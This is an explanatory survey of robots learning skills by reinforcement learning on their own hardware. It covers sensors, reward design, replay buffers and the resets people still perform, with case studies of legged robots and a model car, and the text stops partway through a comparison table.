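# Robots that learn from their own sensors with little human guidance, and what they show about the evolution of skills

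## How a robot learns from its own sensors

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data instead of following a program in which an engineer specifies each motion. The data often comes from people who steer the robot through the task, or from a physics simulator. In on-robot learning, the robot gathers the data itself. It tries the task on its own hardware, mostly failing at first, and records what its cameras, microphones, touch pads and motion sensors detect. This data reflects the robot's actual friction, gear wear and battery charge, which a simulator can only approximate. But every attempt takes time and wears the motors, and a person sometimes has to pick something up off the floor.

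What the robot learns is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

### The learning loop

A robot arm learning to lift a cube reads its sensors at each step, and its policy turns the readings into an action, such as lowering the gripper by a centimetre. The motors carry out the action, and the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the result, perhaps 1 if the cube is off the table and 0 if it isn't. The computer then stores the step as a "transition", which consists of the readings before the action, the action itself, the reward and the readings afterwards. Every so often, a training program uses the stored transitions to adjust the policy so that its later actions earn more reward. This kind of learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning (RL).

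A robot's policy may issue commands dozens of times a second but go minutes or days without being updated. In *Mulligan*, a Stanford study of robot arms, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrain the policy only between rounds of attempts, partly so that all the results in a round come from the same policy.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide by itself. Lowering the gripper earns nothing at the time; it pays off two seconds later. So RL aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

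$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

To choose well, the robot needs to know what return each possible action leads to. That is the action-value function:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

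This value is the average return if the robot is in situation $s$, takes action $a$, and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Nobody has the exact model of the robot's world needed to calculate it directly, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. Training takes a stored transition, compares the critic's estimate for that action with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the critic to shrink the difference. After enough repetitions, the critic's estimates for earlier moves reflect the reward they led to at the end of an attempt. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly.

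### Why old data is worth keeping

"On-policy" RL methods learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, then discard it. This waste hardly matters in a simulator. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) ran 8,192 simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once. Even if each copy moved no faster than a real robot, one second of computing would yield more than two hours of walking data, while a physical robot would yield one second of data in the same time.

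"Off-policy" methods store transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so each transition can be used in many updates. Old transitions remain valid because they record what happened after a certain action, whichever policy chose it. According to As and colleagues, this reuse often reduces the data needed by a factor of ten. They also reused buffers from earlier experiments, which sped up learning on all three of their robots (an arm, a quadruped and a model race car).

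Reusing old data has its own problems. The data goes stale, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that repeated critic updates can introduce error. A large buffer can also hold little information. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) describes half-trained policies that fill the buffer with thousands of nearly identical moments, such as a gripper hovering over an object in almost the same pose.

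In the worst case, the critic's errors compound. If the critic overrates an action, the policy shifts towards it and the robot ends up in situations that the stored data barely covers. The critic's estimates are even worse there, so the next update does more damage. This happened when As and colleagues moved policies from simulation to hardware, and over more than 100 training runs on real robots they worked out a remedy that combines standard techniques. They kept old data in the training set, or collected some with the unchanged policy before training began, and they made only one small policy update for every 20 critic updates. Without the slower policy updates, training failed to improve any of the three robots.

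### What the sensors measure and miss

When a robot learns on its own hardware, its reward usually has to come from its sensors too, so a bad reading can distort both the robot's choice of action and the score that action receives.

A colour camera records appearance, and a depth camera adds the distance to the nearest visible surface at each pixel. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, an image can leave an object's mass, friction and contact state uncertain. A reaching arm may also block the camera's view of its target. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran into several such problems when they used one camera to judge whether a cube was in a tray. Because of perspective, the centre of a cube in the tray appeared outside the tray's outline. A cube in mid-air over the tray looked as if it were inside, and the arm hid the tray at the moment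 of release. It took three corrections to make the detector reliable.

Robots can rely on touch sensors where the camera stops being useful. One common type films the inside of a soft gel pad as it deforms, which gives a detailed picture of the contact; another is a grid of small pressure-sensing elements. Touch sensors are especially good at detecting slip, and even "incipient slip", which *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines as the stage when part of the contact surface has let go but the object as a whole hasn't yet moved. But they register nothing before contact, and a single contact covers only a small patch. Static pressure maps can also miss short-lived events (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, *Learning Physical Interaction*, 2026).

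Microphones are good at picking up collisions, clues to what an object is made of, and the progress of a pour. A contact microphone fixed to the robot picks up the vibrations that physical contact sends through solid parts. *A-SLIP* (2026) uses such vibrations to estimate slip in the hand. But a firm, motionless grip is silent, so sound alone can't confirm that the robot is still holding anything.

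The remaining two sensors measure the robot's own body. A joint encoder measures the angle of a joint, and a computer can work out where a hand or foot is from all the angles and the known lengths of the limbs. The calculation goes wrong when limbs bend or feet slide, two problems that *Interacting Multiple Model Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged Robots* (2026) sets out to handle. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation. The computer has to add up the accelerations to get speed, which also adds up the noise in the measurements.

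In *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk on its own hardware in minutes, with a reward that depended mainly on its speed. Speed estimates from the inertial unit alone drifted from the true speed after a few seconds. Adding the joint encoders stopped most of the drift but made the estimate consistently too low, because the robot had no foot sensors and the calculation had to assume that all four feet were always on the ground. The robot was therefore learning to raise its estimated speed, which was close to but not the same as its real speed.

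### Routes to a skill

The most direct way to teach a robot is to show it what to do. In imitation learning, which needs no reward, a person steers the robot through the task, usually with a hand controller. Training then fits a policy that reproduces the person's commands from the sensor readings recorded at the time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies this method at a much larger scale. It is a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

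Each further demonstration tends to help less than the one before. Ankile and colleagues found one reason in a policy that succeeded 86% of the time. A quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of its failures, so demonstrations spread evenly over the table mostly taught it things it could already do. Plain imitation also can't learn from failed attempts, because they contain nothing to copy.

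The second route is sim-to-real transfer, in which engineers train a policy in a simulator and then run it on the real robot. They usually vary simulated conditions such as friction at random, so that the policy doesn't depend on one particular value. This works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because contact is hard to simulate. The robot arm in As and colleagues' study could find and approach a cube after training in simulation alone, but it often failed to grasp and lift it. Building an accurate simulator can also take days or months per task, according to Jiaheng Hu, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, in Robohub's *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026).

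On-robot trial and error avoids both the simulator and the ceiling on copying. Its drawback is the beginning, when the robot moves more or less at random, which is slow and can break it. So most projects combine routes:

- **Simulation first, then the robot.** After about ten minutes of further training on hardware, including overheads such as resetting the robot, the arm of As and colleagues lifted the cube almost every time. Hu's method, SLAC, gets by with a crude simulator, in which the robot learns a set of safe movements. It then learns on hardware how to use them, and within an hour it reached over 80% success at jobs such as wiping a whiteboard.
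- **Imitation plus a critic.** Ankile and colleagues have a policy copied from people propose several actions, and a critic trained on all the data, failures included, picks one. Together with a better choice of starting positions, this raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over imitation with human corrections.
- **A residual policy on top of a VLA.** The large model stays fixed, and a small learned policy adds corrections to its actions. *VLaRL* (2026) trains the small policy in simulation; Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, train theirs on a physical arm.

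The cost in robot time varies enormously. Ankile and colleagues compiled the figures for four earlier systems, all of which start from demonstrations and then train an arm by RL on hardware:

| System and task | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Robot time | What varied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit-board insertion | 20 | none | 20 min | arm position, 10 × 10 cm |
| ConRFT, wheel insertion | 30 | yes, count not reported | 60 min | object position, 2 cm |
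| HiL-SERL, furniture panel | 20 | yes, count not reported | about 2 h | arm position, 8 cm |
| RL-100, orange juicing | 109 | none | 31.5 h | object position, 29 × 20 cm tray |

The systems can't be ranked from this table because their robot time is counted differently and their tasks aren't equally hard. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a skill "learned in 20 minutes" may work only from nearly the same starting position each time. When Ankile and colleagues ran HiL-SERL in simulation, it succeeded 94% of the time with a narrow range of starting positions and 2% with a wide one (one run each).

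### Four kinds of human help

"Minimal human guidance" can mean several things, because people help a learning robot in at least four ways.

**Demonstrations** are the easiest to count.

An engineer can define **rewards or success labels** with a formula based on sensor readings, such as one for walking speed, or by adding equipment to the surroundings, such as a sensor on a door. A person can also watch and mark each attempt. Or a classifier can learn from photographs of the finished task and then score the attempts, as in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

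**Resets** put the robot or its surroundings back into a starting state after an attempt, which makes learning easier. In a simulated test by Zhu and colleagues, a robot hand had to move an object to a target. Given the object's true position and a hand-written reward, it needed roughly 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. When it had to work from camera images, it never reached the required level without resets. Even the reset-free runs that seemed to succeed produced policies that did badly from other starting points, because the object had spent most of its time near the target during training. One way to avoid manual resets is to pair tasks that undo each other. Another is to have a machine do them, as in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), where a second robot protects, scores and resets a learning humanoid. However, *E2HiL* (2026) reports that reset-free methods often lengthen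 training considerably.

**Choice of task** is the easiest to overlook, since a person has normally settled it before the clock starts.

A robot can run with little human help and still depend heavily on help given beforehand. Telrandhe and Sharma built a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray with one policy and takes it out with another, so each success sets up the next attempt. The robot uses a camera to judge each outcome. A person steps in only when the cube is out of reach or, under one of two scheduling rules, after two failures in a row. In 51 minutes on the real robot, 79% of attempts succeeded under one rule and 66% under the other. People labeled nothing during operation and did few resets, but the policies relied on 119 demonstrations, and people had chosen both tasks and written the rules for switching between them. The robot did not improve during these sessions because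 its policies were frozen. The experiment measured only what practice requires. The placing policy also depended on a fixed starting position, which went unnoticed at first. It worked alone but failed all five attempts in the loop, because every demonstration had started from the same arm position and each attempt in the loop started wherever the last one had ended.

### Artificial evolution

Some roboticists use the word "evolution" for any robot that keeps improving. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a single humanoid that updates itself from its own experience after deployment. Artificial evolution in the stricter sense needs a population of designs or controllers that differ from one another (variation), for example through random changes to their parameters. Those that perform better produce more of the next generation (selection) and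 pass their features on to it (inheritance).

A single reinforcement learner repeatedly adjusts one policy, and the rewards it has collected determine the direction of each adjustment. Artificial evolution instead uses a population of candidates, each of which can stay unchanged throughout its trial, and improvement comes from selecting which ones to copy.

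## Legged robots that learn to walk and keep their balance

Walking is one of the easier skills to learn on a physical robot. The robot's own motion sensors can supply the reward, nobody has to put an object back after each attempt, and a low four-legged robot usually survives falls. Falls are more likely to damage a two-legged robot, so researchers still train most humanoids in simulation.

### From two hours to twenty minutes

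Around 2019, a simple four-legged robot called Minitaur needed about two hours on its own hardware to learn to walk forward. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) cut this to 20 minutes with a more complex robot, the Unitree A1, and used no demonstrations. The robot moved at random for a minute. After that, it acted every 0.05 seconds, and between actions a laptop updated the critic 20 times and the policy once. The robot learned to walk on foam tiles, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, taking about 20 minutes on each. When it fell, it used a separate policy, learned beforehand, to stand up. People lifted it only to keep it inside the training area.

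The first version of the reward was based on speed along the robot's own body axis. A robot moves very fast along that axis when it dives onto its head, so the reward encouraged diving. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used the same type of robot but had it learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. They trained the policy on the model's predictions, so the robot needed fewer real attempts. The robot started on its back, rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. Nobody reset its posture, but people moved it when it ran out of floor. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole. Within 10 more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

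### An algorithm that needs one update per step

Doing 20 updates between actions requires a fast graphics processor and limits how often the robot can act. Bohlinger and colleagues instead used an algorithm called CrossQ, which updates its networks only once per step. Their robot, the HoneyBadger, weighs 12 kg, is 60 cm long and has three motors in each leg. It took 40 actions a second, twice as many as the A1, while the training ran on a MacBook.

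CrossQ changes how the critic learns. As a formula, the match that the critic's training aims for is

$$Q_\phi(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q_\phi(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next situation $s'$, and $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. The same network produces both sides, so every update to the left side also shifts the target on the right. Errors can then feed on themselves until the estimates blow up. The usual cure is a target network, a second copy of the critic that supplies the right-hand side and changes slowly. After each update, its parameters $\bar\phi$ move a small fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the critic's:

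$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\bar\phi + \rho\,\phi$$

With $\rho = 0.005$, a common setting, the copy takes about 140 updates to close half the gap. This lag keeps training stable but slows it down, because changes to the critic take time to affect its targets.

Batch normalisation is another way to steady a neural network. For each feature inside the network, it subtracts the average over the current batch of data and divides by the spread. *CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of CrossQ, explained why this had worked poorly in critics. The actions on the left side of the equation come from the replay buffer and were chosen by older policies, while those on the right come from the current policy. The two groups have different averages, so normalising them separately distorts the comparison between the two sides.

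The solution is to put both groups into one batch, so that the network normalises them with the same averages. Bhatt and colleagues tested this in simulation with an older algorithm, DDPG. Without a target network, DDPG failed to learn any of four tasks, but with the shared normalisation it learned all four and did better than the standard version.

CrossQ applies the same idea to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm that encourages the policy to vary its actions. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that plain CrossQ can be hard to tune on some simulated tasks, and that also normalising the network's weights makes it more stable.

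### What the robot earns, and how it estimates its speed

For walking forward at a target speed $\bar v$, the HoneyBadger's reward at each step is

$$r = \max\left(r_{\text{track}} - 0.1\,\omega^2 - 10\,\theta^2 - 0.0003\,\|\tau\|^2,\; 0\right)$$

The tracking term $r_{\text{track}}$ is 1 when the robot's speed is between one and two times the target. Below the target, it equals $1 - |v-\bar v|/2\bar v$, which drops to 0 when the robot moves backwards at the target speed. The other terms penalize turning ($\omega$, in radians per second), tilting ($\theta$, in radians) and motor torque ($\tau$, in newton-metres).

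Suppose the target is 0.5 m/s and the robot walks at 0.25 m/s without turning. Its body tilts by 0.1 radians (about 6°), and each of its 12 motors applies 5 newton-metres. The tracking term is 0.75, and the penalties are 0.10 for tilt and 0.09 for torque, so the reward is 0.56. A robot that stands still and upright gets 0.5 minus its torque penalty, which is not much lower. In simulation, adding the penalty terms to the tracking term halved the number of falls.

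The robot's estimate of $v$ is too low because it treats all four feet as planted. In a trot, two of the feet are swinging forward through the air. A planted foot moves forward relative to the body only when the body moves backwards, so including the swinging feet in the average pulls the estimate down.

This bias does limited harm because walking faster still tends to raise the estimate. Smith and colleagues had found the same on the A1, which learned to walk well even though its built-in estimator read lower than a virtual-reality tracking system. Noise in the estimate caused more trouble for Bohlinger and colleagues. Their training schedule moved on to harder directions once the robot tracked the easy ones accurately, but they couldn't use it on hardware because the robot couldn't measure its own accuracy reliably.

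### Smoothing the actions and shaping the gait

Early in training, a policy's random exploration makes the legs jitter, which spoils the speed estimate and can damage the robot. A low-pass filter smooths the commands, but it also delays sudden movements that the robot needs for balance. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that it can also slow learning, because the effect of an action then depends on earlier actions. Bohlinger and colleagues used a One-Euro filter, which smooths slow changes heavily and lets fast ones through. In simulation it kept most of the performance of unfiltered control with fewer falls.

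They also compared two ways of turning the policy's output into leg movements:

- **Joint target prediction.** The policy chooses an angle for each joint, within a fixed range around a standing pose. The limit shrinks the number of movements it has to try, but it must discover a gait by itself.
- **Central pattern generator.** A fixed formula makes the legs trot on the spot, lifting each foot by up to 15 cm. The policy only shifts each foot's position, which turns the trot into a walk. The idea comes from neural circuits in the spinal cord that produce rhythmic movement.

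### Results in simulation and on the robot

In simulation, CrossQ learned a good walking policy after one minute of training. DroQ, the algorithm behind *A Walk in the Park*, needed nearly five times as long. The robot also fell least often with CrossQ out of the algorithms tested. With joint targets, the simulated robot reached 1.5 m/s, twice its speed with the pattern generator. But with the pattern generator, it never fell in training and learned to walk in any direction, which it could hardly do at all with joint targets.

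On the real robot, learning to walk forward took 20,000 steps, or about eight minutes of movement. Learning to walk in any direction took 50,000 steps. The times below also include resets and the final evaluation.

| Task on the real robot | Method | Top speed | Falls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office floor | SAC, joint targets | 0.013 m/s | 43 | 40 min |
| Forward, office floor | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.85 m/s | 15 | 25 min |
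| Forward, office floor | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.3 m/s | 38 | 30 min |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.25 m/s | 19 | 19 min |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.33 m/s | 39 | 17 min |
| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint targets | none | 6 | 25 min |
| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways | 43 | 33 min |

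The simulation correctly predicted that joint targets allow more speed, at least on a smooth floor, but its predictions about falls were badly wrong. With the pattern generator, the robot never fell in simulation but fell around 40 times per run on hardware, largely because its leg movements kept triggering a safety stop that protects the joints near their limits. In the one hardware run where the joint-target policy hardly fell, it had learned to stand still, perhaps because standing earns a fairly high reward.

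The SAC comparison isn't a clean test of the algorithm. That run also used a different filter and half as many actions per second.

The robot learned without demonstrations, and a formula scored every step. But a person had to pick it up after each fall and turn it around at the edge of the area. The engineers had also chosen the standing pose, the range of each joint and, for the pattern generator, the gait. They report no broken parts.

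### A robot that never starts over

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that could learn for over an hour with as few resets as possible. It is a physical version of the Ant, a simulated four-legged creature that reinforcement learning researchers have used as a test for years. The robot weighs 1.2 kg, has eight motors and gets its power through a cable. The parts cost about $2,200, or about $500 with cheaper motors.

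Most walking experiments consist of episodes, each of which ends with a fall or a time limit and a return to the start. The Open Ant has no episodes. It walks back and forth across a circle with a radius of 30 cm, and at each step its reward is the distance it has moved in the goal direction:

$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) \cdot u_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the robot's position on the floor, and $u_t$ is an arrow of length 1 that points in the goal direction. Suppose the robot moves 1.2 cm east and 0.9 cm north in one step. If the goal direction is due east, $u_t = (1, 0)$ and the reward is 1.2 cm. If the goal direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the same direction the robot moved, the reward is $1.2 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.5$ cm. If the goal direction is due west, the reward is −1.2 cm.

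While the goal direction stays the same, these rewards add up to the robot's net progress in that direction, so it gains nothing by rocking back and forth. When the robot leaves the circle on the far side, the goal direction changes to point back at the centre. For example, a robot heading east that reaches a point 31 cm east of the centre gets a new goal direction of due west. This direction then stays fixed until the robot has crossed the circle and left it on the other side.

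An overhead webcam tracks the robot's position, so the reward doesn't have the errors found in the HoneyBadger's speed estimate. But the robot can learn only under a camera.

The researchers tested two algorithms on the standard robot, with five 80-minute runs for each. SARSA(λ) is a simple on-policy method that predates the deep learning era. It divides the sensor readings into coarse, overlapping boxes and learns a value for each of eight half-second movements that the researchers designed by hand. In every run it learned to walk at 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour. SAC, which uses neural networks and chooses joint positions directly, also learned to walk in every run, as it did on the cheaper version of the robot. Its policies moved the robot around more and tangled the cable more often. Whenever the cable tangled, a person paused the experiment, freed the robot and put it back in the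 circle.

The robot using SARSA(λ) did not learn entirely "from scratch". The algorithm's settings came from a search over 100 configurations in simulation, and the robot's movements were based on observations of how animals and other robots walk. The physical robot only had to learn when to use each movement.

An hour of learning strains the hardware. During development, the feet wore through from repeated impacts, a hip cover fractured and leg housings cracked. Lupu and colleagues added rubbery 3D-printed "socks" and stronger parts. Plastic gears wore down in the cheaper motors. These motors also overheat more easily, so the team had to improve the cooling before the robot could manage long runs. In one experiment, a leg with a missing screw broke off, but the robot was walking again after a 10-minute repair. The feet also ground fine dust out of the fibreboard floor, which altered the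 friction while the robot was learning.

The researchers used the same robot to check simulation results against hardware. They trained 2,304 policies in a simulator and ran ten of them, chosen to cover a range of speeds, on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came only sixth on hardware. A simulator can evidently produce policies that work but predict poorly which one is best.

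### Why two legs are harder

A standing quadruped has a foot near each corner of its body, and its weight sits low between them. A humanoid balances a high weight over two small feet. Engineers describe the difference with the capture point, the spot on the floor where a robot would have to put its foot to bring itself to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum,

$$\xi = p + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}}$$

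where $p$ is the point on the floor below the centre of mass, $v$ is the horizontal speed, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. For a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, a push that sets it moving at 0.5 m/s puts the capture point 15 cm ahead. That may well be beyond its toes, in which case it has to step or fall. With the centre of mass at 0.3 m, the same push moves the capture point only 9 cm, and the feet of a quadruped cover a much larger area.

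A robot learning to walk loses its balance constantly at first, and a humanoid falls further than a shorter robot. Researchers often hang the robot from a fixed frame to protect it. But the frame pulls on the robot when it moves away, so the robot learns partly from forces that won't be there when it walks without the frame.

### A robot arm as teacher

*Robot Trains Robot* replaces the frame with a robot arm that senses force and moves with the learner. The learner is ToddlerBot, a humanoid robot that is 56 cm tall and weighs 3.4 kg. It walks on a treadmill, and four elastic ropes connect its shoulders to the arm.

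The arm yields when the humanoid moves horizontally. During training, the arm lowers by 2 cm, gradually removing almost all of its support. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls too hard on the ropes, the arm lifts it up and sets it going again.

The treadmill solves the problem of measuring speed. A controller speeds up or slows down the belt according to the pull on the ropes and the lean of the robot's body, so that the belt matches the robot's pace. The reward can then use the belt's speed:

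$$r = \exp\left(-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2\right)$$

An error of 0.05 m/s gives a reward of 0.78, and an error of 0.1 m/s gives 0.37.

The researchers first trained the robot's walking policy in 1,000 simulated environments with different friction, mass and joint properties. A separate network turned each environment's properties into a list of numbers, called a code, that adjusted the policy's behaviour. The researchers then searched for a single code that worked reasonably well in all the environments. On the real robot, they kept the policy fixed and used RL to change only this code and a new critic. After 20 minutes, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the simulation-trained policy.

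In a test at 0.15 m/s, the vertical force between the arm and the robot averaged 0.95 newtons after this training, compared with 3.7 newtons when the policy had the code from simulation and no further learning. The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so by the end it was carrying nearly all of its own weight.

The researchers repeated the training with one part changed at a time, three runs each:

- **An arm that stayed still** dragged the robot backwards and made learning worse.
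- **An arm that stayed high** made the reward rise quickly, but performance collapsed once the arm came down.
- **An arm that started low** let the robot fall so often that it collected poor data and learned slowly.
- **Retraining the whole policy** instead of the code worked at first and then collapsed.

In a second task, the humanoid learned from scratch. It hung from the arm by ropes, which are hard to simulate, and learned to swing as high as it could by moving its legs, as a child does on a swing. The reward was based on the size of the regular back-and-forth force on the arm, and the robot learned to swing within 15 minutes. During part of the training, the arm either helped the swing along or worked against it. Both worked better than keeping the arm still, and helping worked best. The researchers think that helping gave the critic data from high swings before the policy could produce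 them.

The arm took over most of the resets and some of the scoring, but people still had to design its schedule separately for each task. The report of the experiments mentions no damage. The arm can carry only 5 kg, so a full-sized humanoid would need an industrial arm or a crane.

### Thirteen minutes and 440 falls

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) tried to do without the treadmill and to estimate the robot's speed without relying on its feet. Two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, have learned to walk with STRIDE, but so far only in simulation.

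Its reward needs only an inertial unit. When the robot gets a command to walk at 0.5 m/s, a reference speed rises gradually from zero to 0.5. The robot adds up its own accelerations to estimate its speed. If the estimate is below the reference, a formula sets a positive goal acceleration $g$, which grows the longer the shortfall lasts. The robot then earns

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\alpha\,(2g - \alpha)}{\alpha_{\max}^2}$$

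where $\alpha$ is its actual acceleration, smoothed to remove the natural jerk of each step, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.75 m/s². With a goal of 0.5 m/s², a robot that accelerates at exactly that rate earns 0.44, and one that manages half of it earns 0.33. Accelerating backwards at 0.25 m/s² earns −0.56. Staying still earns exactly 0, so this term gives a robot no reason to settle for standing.

Because a robot that walks at a steady speed isn't accelerating either, a second term rewards it for keeping its estimated speed close to the reference. Further terms penalise falls, turning, leaning and abrupt actions.

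STRIDE's learning algorithm, XQC, builds on CrossQ. Stiff joints and mirroring made it much faster. Stiff joints follow the policy's commands closely, so the effects of each action are easier to predict. Mirroring works because a humanoid's left and right sides match. When the program draws a transition from the replay buffer, it swaps left and right half the time, so a step with one leg also teaches the robot about the other.

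| Setting (simulation) | Runs that learned to walk | G1: time, falls | T1: time, falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 4 of 4 | 13 min, 443 | 13 min, 437 |
| Without mirroring | 4 of 4 | 21 min, 646 | 18 min, 583 |
| With softer joints | 6 of 6 | 22 min, 689 | 66 min, 2,567 |
| Without mirroring, with softer joints | 5 of 10 | 49 min, 1,942 | 82 min, 3,250 |

The times cover only runs that succeeded. Nearly all the falls happened before the robot could walk, so STRIDE's robots fell about once every two seconds during those 13 minutes. A simulated robot can be reset instantly and without damage. On hardware, if someone took 30 seconds to stand the robot up each time, 440 falls would add more than three and a half hours. The HoneyBadger, which is low and weighs 12 kg, fell at most 43 times in a run. Both of these humanoids are over a metre tall, so they would need something like the arm in *Robot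 Trains Robot*, or a policy that limits the damage from each fall.

A real inertial unit would also be less accurate than the simulated one, which had no noise or bias. Because a real unit measures gravity along with motion, a 1° error in the robot's estimate of which way is down would make gravity look like a horizontal acceleration of 0.17 m/s². After three seconds, the speed estimate would be off by 0.5 m/s, which is the entire commanded speed. Bohlinger and Peters expect such errors to build up in the reward for steady speed and plan to try the method on both real robots.

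### Learning to balance in simulation

A robot can instead do all its falling in simulation. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a single policy for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid to resist pushes, fall gently and get up again. During training, the critic received the simulator's exact values for the capture point, centre of mass and momentum, which are hard to measure on a falling robot. The reward also depended on keeping the capture point within the area covered by the feet. The policy itself used only readings that the real robot has.

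Training began with joints ten times as strong as the real ones, so that the policy could discover ways of getting up. The researchers then added pushes, varied the starting positions and gradually lowered the joints' strength to its real level. The policy learned to respond to light pushes with the ankles, stronger ones with the hips and even stronger ones by taking a step. When a push exceeded about 300 newtons, the robot caught itself with its hands and then stood up again.

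The robot got back to standing in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials, taking five seconds on average. It did worse in a second simulator with stricter contact physics. If the researchers pushed it with more than 100 newtons while it was getting up from sitting or lying on its back, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

The real robot stood up in all ten attempts from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions. In three of them its joints began to vibrate afterwards, and the researchers stepped in as a precaution. The robot needed no trial and error on the hardware, though this test was much smaller than the one in simulation. A version without the balance information and the gradual training schedule never stood up, even in simulation. Because both were missing, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

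### Continuing to learn on the robot

Simulation-trained policies still lose some of their performance on real hardware, and further learning can make them worse before it makes them better. As and colleagues showed why their remedy of slow policy updates helps. When a robot leaves the simulator, its critic is suddenly wrong about many situations. The resulting error in each policy update is at most roughly

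$$\beta\, C\, q^M e$$

Here $e$ is the critic's error, $q$ is the share of it that remains after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before each policy update. $C$ measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy, and $\beta$ is the size of the policy's steps. If each critic update removes 5% of the remaining error, only 36% of the original error is left after the twenty updates that the researchers used.

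The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, performed noticeably worse when learning began with an empty replay buffer. Learning was more stable when the robot first walked for 5,000 steps with its policy unchanged to collect data.

The Go1 had something to learn on the real robot only because the researchers had deliberately trained it in simulation on a narrow range of speeds, which made its policy less robust. When they trained it on the full range in 8,192 simulated copies, it walked well on the real robot with no further learning. A policy trained in only 128 copies did just as well in simulation but was much less steady on hardware. So a quadruped trained in a good simulator may have little left to learn about ordinary walking on flat ground. The case for learning on the real robot is stronger where the simulator is wrong, or where the robot or its surroundings change.

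As and colleagues also tested slow policy updates on a simulated humanoid by making the floor more slippery after its first round of training. The updates kept its learning stable. On their real robots, a person still had to carry out the resets and monitor safety.

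## Wheeled robots that learn to drive and navigate

A wheeled robot doesn't have to learn to stay upright. Its typical failure is a collision, which can damage the robot or leave it stuck against a wall. To learn without constant human help, it needs a way to detect a crash and get moving again.

### A small car on a slippery track

In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Agile Driving*, Honda and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale model car on a circular track with a very slippery floor and walls of flexible ducting. The car had aluminium bumpers at both ends and a speed limit of 3 m/s. It carried an inertial unit, wheel sensors and a laser scanner (lidar) that measured the distance to the walls. The policy chose a speed and a steering angle 50 times a second.

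The reward at each step was

$$r = v - |v|\,c$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $c$ is 1 if the laser scan indicates a collision and 0 otherwise. A car moving forward as it hits the wall earns nothing for that step, the same as a parked car. The crash also ends the attempt, so the car misses the reward it could have earned by driving on.

After a crash, a conventional controller called MPPI took over and drove the car away from the wall. MPPI draws many random sequences of speed and steering commands, predicts with a simple formula where each would take the car in the next 0.1 seconds, and favours the best ones. This randomness made the car restart from different positions, which gave the policy more varied practice.

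Training lasted up to 200 attempts of at most 10 seconds each, or at most 33 minutes of driving. All the learning ran on the car's own computer, and driving paused after each attempt while the computer updated the policy. Nobody gave demonstrations or reset the car by hand, but engineers had written the reward and supplied the recovery controller.

### Where the real car disagreed with the simulator

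Honda and Hosogaya compared PPO, an on-policy method; SAC, an off-policy method; and TD-MPC2, which learns a world model and uses it to plan. They tested each algorithm on the car and in a simulator with a similarly slippery floor, both driving the car directly and training a residual policy to correct MPPI's commands.

| Algorithm | In simulation | On the real car |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | improved little | drove fast but kept hitting the walls |
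| SAC | beat MPPI; best of all as a residual policy | ended up barely moving |
| TD-MPC2 | beat MPPI, with large swings between attempts | the only one to beat MPPI consistently |

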